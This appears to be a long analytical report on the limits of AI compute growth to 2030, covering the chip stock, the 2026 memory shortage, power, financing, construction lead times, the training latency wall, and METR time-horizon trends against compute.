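After a surge in sales, the stock of AI chips can grow faster than sales for a while, because it is still small compared with yearly additions. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled during 2025, which means about 10 million were added that year. The table shows how the stock would grow if additions kept increasing 2.5-fold each year and no chips wore out.

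| Year | Added during the year | Stock at the end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 million | 15 million | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 25 million | 40 million | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 62.5 million | 102.5 million | 2.6-fold |

The growth rate of the stock gradually falls towards the growth rate of sales. The surge of 2023 will therefore keep fading from the stock figures for some years, even if sales never slow again, so a fall from 3.3 to 2.6 isn't evidence of a new shortage.

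Epoch AI sees some signs since 2024 that sales are slowing further, but none are statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips, since Nvidia recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Other suppliers can also change the total quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65% in three months, but their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because Google moved to a more powerful design.

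These figures support the 2030 forecast. Epoch AI reasoned that if one developer can obtain a fifth of the world's output, a training run that needs 20 million H100-equivalents requires about 100 million worldwide. At the present growth rate, companies would add more than that in 2028 alone. If yearly additions only doubled each year from now on, they would pass 100 million in 2029. The forecast can therefore hold even if growth in chip sales slows considerably, provided developers still want to use so many chips for one run.

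Power capacity at single sites is also ahead of the forecast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power, which covers servers but not cooling, at 946 megawatts. Adding a fifth for cooling and other overheads brings the total to about 1.1 gigawatts. The 2024 study expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so the industry reached the lower end four years early. The largest site's capacity would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year to reach 6 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and nearly 1.9-fold a year to reach 16 gigawatts.

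The record for computing capacity at one site has been growing faster than that, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year, although part of the gain came from better chips rather than more electricity. The next few doublings will also be harder to supply with electricity. In 2024 the factories that used the most power, such as aluminium smelters, used about a gigawatt, so few utilities have ever connected a customer as large as the forecast requires.

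### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM is made of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, so it competes with ordinary DRAM for the same factories. Each HBM stack consists of several DRAM dies connected by vertical wires. At the Korean seminar, Choi Jeong-dong of TechInsights explained that HBM needs far more wafers than ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory because its dies are larger and the manufacturer also has to stack and test them.

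Part of the extra area holds the vertical connections, which store no data. Stacking also increases losses, because one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack. For example, if each layer of a 12-layer stack has a 99% chance of working after assembly, only about 89% of stacks will work, and the manufacturer loses the good dies in the other 11%.

Memory makers can therefore raise HBM output quickly only by giving up a larger amount of ordinary memory. Epoch AI's 2024 study attributes much of that year's two- to threefold rise in HBM volume to production lines converted from ordinary DRAM. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, published two years later by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the same shift on a larger scale. It reports that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all acknowledge favouring HBM. SK Hynix, Nvidia's main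 supplier, has gone furthest and earned higher profit margins as a result.

Other buyers of memory bear part of the cost. In June, Uko (2026) reported in *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action* that the shortage could raise prices for carmakers, medical equipment companies and telecommunications firms. AI companies also need ordinary memory, because servers contain DRAM and flash storage as well as HBM. Moving a production line to HBM can therefore ease a data centre's shortage of HBM but worsen its shortage of ordinary memory.

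When a model answers a question, the chips first process the whole prompt at once, and the speed of their arithmetic usually limits this stage. They then generate the answer one token at a time. For each token, they have to read the model's parameters from memory again, along with stored data about the conversation so far, so memory speed often limits this second stage.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the numbers for Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, on one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576,000 gigabytes a second, so reading them once takes about 0.9 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 such readings, or 0.87 seconds. The rack can share these readings among many users by answering them all at the same time. But each user also adds about half a millisecond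 of memory time, to read their own conversation, and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. For a group of B users, the time in milliseconds is roughly the larger of two quantities:

memory time = 869 + 0.5B, arithmetic time = 1.5B

They are equal at about 870 users. With fewer users than that, faster memory would speed up the work and faster arithmetic would not. (This holds for prompts of 8,000 tokens on hardware that works perfectly. Real racks are slower, and Epoch AI adjusts its final estimates for that.)

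Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, have much longer records to read. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second if each prompt had 8,000 tokens. With prompts 16 times as long (128,000 tokens), which are typical of long agent tasks, they could generate only 500 million tokens a second, one-fortieth as many.

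FLOP alone is therefore a poor measure of how much work the world's chips can do for agents. Epoch AI built an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Li used it in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference came from newer chips with faster memory and better connections. Each of these chips also needs more memory, which is the hardest component to buy.

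Demand seems to have grown faster. The number of tokens Google processes has risen about tenfold a year, as has the estimated total for all providers. Even 4.6-fold annual growth in supply would not keep up with that. The comparison is rough, though, because token counts don't account for model size, and a small model can generate many times as many tokens as a large one on the same chip. In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that a shortage of computing power for users was probably near, and expected it to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

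New memory factories will take time to ease the shortage. CSIS expects no relief before late 2027 from the plants SK Hynix plans in the United States and South Korea, and CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites industry forecasts that shortages could last through at least 2027. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won on four memory factories in the south-west of South Korea, but the government there hopes to prepare the industrial sites within five years, so those plants may come too late for this shortage. In China, the memory maker CXMT is expanding quickly, but Choi expects it to concentrate on ordinary DRAM for now. That could still help indirectly, because cheaper Chinese DRAM would give the Korean companies another reason to move production to HBM.

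Memory makers have reason to be careful about expanding, because their industry has repeatedly built factories when prices were high and then lost money when the new capacity opened all at once. Kim argues that AI has changed this pattern because AI companies have begun to make profits, which should keep demand up. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), a September analysis for CSIS, still lists future overcapacity among the risks. If memory makers share that fear, they will build less than their customers are asking for today, and the shortage will last longer.

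### Whether chips have replaced electricity as the tightest limit

In 2024 Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first constraint developers would meet. By 2026 a common view was that chips had overtaken it. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, calls chip production "a binding constraint on the pace of the AI compute buildout" because demand has outpaced many manufacturers' forecasts and new factories take years to build. This is strong evidence of a chip shortage but weaker evidence of a shift away from electricity, because chips can become a constraint without any improvement in the power supply.

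Manufacturers' 2024 forecasts fit this explanation. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year, and SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow 60% a year. Since then, the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 150% a year. Better chip designs account for part of that growth, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the companies planned for less demand than they got.

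The electricity supply for AI grew faster than Epoch AI had assumed. Its mid-range forecast was that AI data centres in the United States would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 by 47% a year, reaching about 6.5 gigawatts at the start of 2026. By then, the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, which implies that chips there needed more than 7 gigawatts. The gap then widened. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts worldwide use in July 2026 at "tens of gigawatts", and even 20 gigawatts would mean about 14 in the United States, compared with a forecast of about 8. OpenAI alone tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025.

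The main reason is probably that electricity is cheap compared with the chips it runs. In 2024 an H100 cost about $30,000. Epoch AI calculated that building enough gas-fired generation for one chip, and paying for the power it used, would add at most $6,000, or 20%, even with carbon capture. It expected the figure to rise to 40% by 2030 as chips delivered more computing per dollar. A company that has already bought the chips will pay a very high price for power rather than leave them idle. Paying more can't solve a memory shortage, because once every HBM factory is full, a higher bid only takes memory from another AI company.

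Even so, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026), which covers a November report by the International Energy Agency, concludes that power grids, not AI chips, are the real bottleneck. According to the article, power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centres, and 93 large projects have a total planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. That is an average of about 540 megawatts each, more than half the size of Colossus 2.

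CNAS and the energy agency's report may both be right, because one concerns a worldwide limit and the other a local one. CNAS is concerned with how many chips the industry can make and buy in 2026, which memory and packaging limit worldwide. A grid limits what a company can build in a particular place. Chips can go wherever there is power, so a congested grid in Virginia delays projects there without necessarily reducing the world's total. Sales figures can't settle the question because they include chips that have been paid for but not switched on. It would be more useful to know how many chips are idle for lack of power and how many powered buildings still need chips.

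If the memory shortage ends in 2027 or 2028 and chip sales keep growing at their present rate, electricity is likely to become the tighter limit again before 2030. Suppose the stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year for four years from the start of 2026, and chips become 1.28 times as energy-efficient each year, the long-run trend in the 2024 study. The power they need would then rise from 10 gigawatts to about 145 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI projected only 90 gigawatts for all US data centres that year and thought that adding more than about 100 gigawatts for AI would take an unprecedented effort.

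## Money, construction time and the length of a training run

A developer that can get enough chips and electricity still has to pay for them, wait for builders to finish the data centre, and complete its training run before newer methods overtake it. In *AI and Compute*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) thought such limits would soon slow the growth of training compute. Enough time has passed to check their forecast.

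### A slowdown forecast in 2022

OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute behind the largest AI models had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing more than elevenfold a year. Lohn and Musser extended this trend and priced it at Google's cloud rates. On that trend, the largest training run would cost about $13 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and more than the annual output of the United States by June 2026. Even if a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the cost would pass US output by May 2027, less than a year later.

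Lohn and Musser were right that the trend in training compute had to break. If it had continued, the largest run of September 2026 would have taken about 10^31 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The break had probably begun before they wrote, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for 2020. But training compute still grew four- to fivefold a year. They had expected progress to depend far more on better algorithms and hardware than on "massive increases in compute usage", but developers improved algorithms and hardware while also massively increasing compute.

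Cost was one of Lohn and Musser's three reasons for expecting a slowdown. They thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on a single model as was spent on the search for the Higgs boson. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. That money also paid for experiments and for serving customers, so it isn't the cost of one model, but investors have tolerated much larger bills than Lohn and Musser expected.

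They also predicted that by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. The prediction failed because no developer tried to use all the chips for one run, but their estimate of the total computing power available was surprisingly close. They assumed that data centres received 35 million processors a year, that each lasted three years, and that each performed 163 trillion operations a second, which comes to 1.7×10^22 operations a second. The 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in January 2026 come to about 1.5×10^22. The industry had far fewer chips than they assumed, but the chips were much faster.

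Their last reason was that "traffic jams" would form as processors passed results to one another. Megatron-Turing, one of the largest models of the time, ran on 4,480 chips, and some experts doubted that developers could spread the work across many more. Grok 3, a later model from Elon Musk's company xAI, needed a cluster of over 100,000. Engineers have therefore raised this limit considerably, though the same problem returns in larger runs.

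### How long spending can keep growing

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the capital spending plans of the four companies that build the most data centres. All four raised their planned spending during 2026.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
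| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Together they plan to spend $720–740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five companies at up to $828 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in October. That figure includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for over $1 trillion of it, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026).

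These five companies used to pay for construction out of their profits, but that is ending. Epoch AI finds that their capital spending has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown 23%. On those trends, spending overtook cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Amazon had $26 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2025 and $1.2 billion a year later. Further growth at this pace requires outside money, and The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares.

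Anthropic depends even more on future income. Fortune reported in November that the company's third-quarter filing showed revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company also made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

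So far, lenders have been willing to finance large AI projects. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the project when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose can borrow $34.5 billion to buy Google's chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%, partly because it lacks Broadcom's protection and partly because its holders are repaid last.

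Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers. But The Information says capital has become the main bottleneck, in an article introducing a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. These companies rent out AI chips and don't have Google's income to borrow against, so money could well be their tightest limit even if it isn't Anthropic's.

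Lenders' willingness to lend could also change quickly. In November 2026, Reuters reported a Bank of England warning that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Circular financing can spread losses. Under the Broadcom deal, for example, if Anthropic couldn't pay, Broadcom would lose a major customer and could owe its lenders up to $29 billion at the same time.

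Even with willing lenders, the size of the world economy limits spending on AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Genewein and colleagues assume that hardware spending grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, spending would rise from 1% to a share s of world output in ln(s / 1%) / ln(2.5) years. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for growth of 70% a year, the recent pace at the large cloud companies.

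| Share of world output | Years at 2.5-fold growth | Years at 1.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 8.7 |

Growth in world output of 3% a year would add only a month or two to the 2.5-fold column. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year would reach a tenth of world output by early 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth in spending feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

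Financial analysts expect a much earlier slowdown. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest cloud companies rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying near that level until 2030. Such forecasts have recently been far too low. The Next Web reports that the consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. But if analysts are right this time, the computing power of the new chips bought each year would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The total stock of computing power would still grow, but more slowly.

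The leading developers can delay this for a while by using a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% within five years and could not increase their share much further.

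### Why larger clusters may take longer to build

Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity, not because it lacked the money. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that such delays will get longer as projects grow.

Edelman and Ho argue that investors don't know what a much larger AI system would earn, so few would pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, when they could lose hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors would sooner pay for a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting product earns, and then decide about the next. Each round therefore takes at least as long as the lead time, which is the time between planning a project and releasing the resulting model. Edelman and Ho estimate that the lead time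 rises with the size of the investment, because a company has to build things it could previously rent or buy.

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
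| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year of delay. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect the accumulated delays to push this back to about 2035. They add that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers used a larger share of their compute for training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites their argument as a reason to model slower growth.

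How much construction time slows the growth of compute depends on whether investors wait to see how one cluster performs before funding the next. If a company doesn't wait, and every year orders a cluster 2.5 times as large as the last, compute can grow 2.5-fold a year even if each cluster takes three years to build. The clusters all arrive three years after they are ordered, but one still arrives each year. Without waiting, growth slows only if lead times keep getting longer. If each tenfold increase in cluster size adds a year to the lead time, each cluster takes about five months longer than the one before, so they arrive every 1.4 years and compute grows 1.9-fold a year. If a tenfold increase adds only four months, compute grows about 2.2-fold a year.

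The commitments of 2026 weaken the first half of the argument, because they suggest that investors aren't waiting for results. Lenders financed Anthropic's five data centres before construction began, based on future rent, and several developers are building them at the same time.

The second half of Edelman and Ho's argument would fail if large sites took no longer to build than small ones. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a wider range for the big sites that Epoch AI tracks, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. These times start when land clearing or construction becomes visible, so they leave out much of the planning and permitting that Edelman and Ho count. Meta's Hyperion site fits their argument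 better, since it is over 1.5 gigawatts and has an expected lead time of four to five years.

Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is growing three- to fourfold a year, which is also faster than Edelman and Ho assumed. But both companies mostly rent their compute, so they can expand into data centres that others planned years ago. The world's chip supply is a better test. Its growth has held steady since 2024, but the memory shortage is the kind of delay that Edelman and Ho predict in their table. The lead-time argument therefore looks stronger for chip factories than for data centres.

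### Why more chips can't always shorten a training run

Developers can also get more compute by training for longer. But Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* observes that runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and methods would go out of date. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the length of runs has been growing about 1.4-fold each year and would reach a year around 2029, with a 90% range from 2026 to 2036. If runs then stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster.

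Adding chips speeds up only the parts of training that can happen at the same time. A training program takes a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and calculates how every parameter should change. It can divide the batch among many chips, but it can't start the next batch until the parameters are updated. Within each batch, the data also has to pass through the model's layers in order, and the corrections then pass through them in reverse. At each layer, the chips exchange results, which takes a few millionths of a second however many chips there are.

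These delays set a minimum time for the whole run:

minimum run time = (training tokens / batch size) × layers × delay per layer

The first part is the number of steps, and the other two give the shortest time one step can take. Epoch AI's example has 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a delay of 9 microseconds (millionths of a second) for each exchange. Each layer needs two exchanges on the way forward and two on the way back, which take 36 microseconds in total, so one step through all 120 layers takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. The table applies this to three sizes of run, with 20 training tokens per parameter.

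| Training compute | Training tokens | Steps | Minimum run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP, about the largest run today | 58 trillion | 14 million | 17 hours |
| 2×10^29 FLOP, the 2024 forecast for 2030 | 820 trillion | 200 million | 10 days |
| 2×10^31 FLOP | 8,200 trillion | 2 billion | 102 days |

The delay hardly matters today because a shortage of chips already makes runs last months. At 2×10^31 FLOP, however, a run can't be completed in three months even with unlimited chips, a limit researchers call the latency wall. In a 2024 study of scaling, Epoch AI assumed larger batches, longer delays and runs of up to nine months, and estimated that the wall lies between 3×10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. If training compute grows fourfold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, developers won't reach the lower end of that range before 2032.

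That calculation assumes the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which few developers now follow. A model trained on 670 tokens per parameter, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, needs nearly six times as many steps for the same compute. With the same batch size and depth, it would reach the three-month limit at about 6×10^29 FLOP instead of 2×10^31. That is only slightly above the 2030 forecast.

Developers can raise the limit on the size of a training run in several ways, and even modest reductions in the minimum time help a lot. In the example, that time rises with the square root of compute, so halving it allows a run four times as large in the same period. Larger batches are the most promising method, because they reduce the number of steps. A batch of 60 million tokens, the size some people think OpenAI used for GPT-4, would cut the minimum time in the example by a factor of 15. But each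 batch is used to estimate the best change to the parameters, and once that estimate is accurate, adding more text to the batch helps little. Researchers call this point the critical batch size. It seems to rise as models improve, but how fast is uncertain.

In a shallower model, data passes through fewer layers. In some experiments, researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with only a small loss of performance. Those experiments don't show that a model trained from the start with half the layers would learn equally well, and few published studies have tested how depth should grow with model size.

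Faster links between chips would shorten each exchange. Putting more chips in each server also helps, because fewer messages have to leave it. Meta says it saved tens of microseconds by rewriting its communication software for Llama 3.1. But delay has improved more slowly than any other important measure of AI hardware since 2017. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimate that unless the training method also changes, better links could make the largest possible run at most a hundred times as big.

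The model also predicts that training will become less efficient long before it reaches the wall. When a developer divides the same work among more chips, each chip handles smaller blocks of numbers. Halving the sides of a square block cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data to be moved only fourfold, so chips spend more of their time waiting for data. With 2024 hardware and methods, three-month runs would begin to waste computing power this way at about 10^28 FLOP, roughly ten times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. Developers would reach that scale around mid-2028 if training compute grew fourfold a year. They could go further, but each further gain would cost more. If batches can grow as fast as one 2024 experiment suggests, the waste would start only at about 3×10^30 FLOP.

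All these estimates concern pretraining, where the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate its attempts, and every token needs its own pass through the layers. With the delays in Epoch AI's example, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes at least 22 seconds and one of a million tokens at least 36 minutes, compared with 4.3 milliseconds for a pretraining step. Developers can generate thousands of attempts at once and start new ones before the slowest finish. But adding chips can't reduce the minimum time for a single attempt, so the delay will matter more as developers train agents on longer tasks.

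## Whether capabilities slow when compute growth slows

Chip sales are growing more slowly than in 2023, and a shortage of memory, money or electricity could slow the growth of compute further. How much that would slow AI progress depends on how closely capabilities follow compute. METR's time horizons are useful for testing this because they measure models from 2019 to 2026 on one scale, and three researchers have proposed a formula that relates them to compute.

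### How METR measures time horizons

METR gives the same software tasks to AI agents and to paid professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the average time of the people who completed it, however long the AI takes. Each agent attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes people t hours. P is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter k determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 0.8, so it is always shorter than h.

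A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at tasks that a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most work, because each is self-contained and a computer can score it. People attempt them without background knowledge of the project, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to an experienced one's.

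### A formula linking time horizons to compute

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, who works at METR, wrote *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* in November 2025. They start from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. In the first equation, the horizon is an unspecified function of effective compute. In the second, methods improve faster with more experimental compute, E, and β is positive because new ideas get harder to find as methods get better.

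Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value, and algorithms then improve λ/β times as fast as experimental compute grows. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

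Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β. At these values, a tenfold increase in training compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long if methods stayed the same, and 7.7 times as long if experimental compute also rose tenfold and had time to produce better methods. Growth rates in this formula are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of compute doubles the time the horizon takes to double.

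The formula holds only if γ stays constant. To check this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose methods barely differ between sizes. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other tests. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for the larger models having too little training text for their size. But the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

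The formula also assumes that compute is the only input to research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as an input, halving compute growth cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Their model assumes that AI systems doing research cannot make up for scarce compute.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which compute grows at about its past pace until 2028 and then more slowly. AI would first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the growth rate halves on a given date, a milestone that was one year away takes two years, and one that was four years away takes eight. If the levelling off at the top of the Llama and Qwen data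 is real, delays are much longer, rising from two years to seven for week-long tasks.

### Why time horizons grew faster in 2025 and 2026

A year later, METR's measurements showed no sign of a slowdown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025, they had doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The paper also found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

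This casts some doubt on the formula, but it doesn't contradict the forecast itself, which expects no slowdown before 2028. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate since 2018. If that still held, tenfold growth in horizons would need roughly tenfold growth in compute. The computing power of the chips sold worldwide grows only 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate horizons would double about every nine months.

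However, world chip sales are a poor guide to the leading developers' compute, because the total stock of chips has grown faster than sales and these developers have taken a growing share of it. Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown three- to fourfold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, so their compute has grown roughly 4.5- to 6-fold a year. Under the formula, this growth implies a doubling every 4.6 to 5.5 months, which accounts for a large part of the speed-up but not all of it. These figures include chips that serve customers, so research compute may have grown at a different rate.

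Another part may come from changes in the tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). This was mostly because the new tasks lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The measurement is weakest for long tasks, because people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the rest.

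As models approached the limit of that task set, the readings became very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The harder tasks of November 2026 address this problem but make comparisons over time more difficult. On the January set, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. An increase from 320 minutes to 27 hours in a year is fivefold, or a doubling every 5.1 months, which is close to what the formula gives for the leading companies' compute. The two readings come from different tasks, so 5.1 months isn't a better estimate than 3.6. But a change of tasks could have an effect at least as large as the gap between the formula and METR's trend.

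Statisticians have also questioned whether equal multiples of human time are equally hard steps for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from measuring progress in human time. This can't explain the growth since then, because beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

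The doubling time seems robust to errors in METR's figures for how long people take to complete tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied those times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

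A shift in how developers use compute probably explains more of the speed-up than measurement does. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of trend line on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, including METR's, separate lines for reasoning models and all other models fit best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Reinforcement learning, longer outputs and greater use of inference compute arrived within a few months of one another, so the data can't separate their effects.

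The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't targeted. The three measures that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. METR's November results fit this pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

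Progress on ordinary work may be slower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Messier tasks would explain shorter horizons, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. This suggests that the speed-up itself is partly specific to tasks with checkable answers, though four months is a short period.

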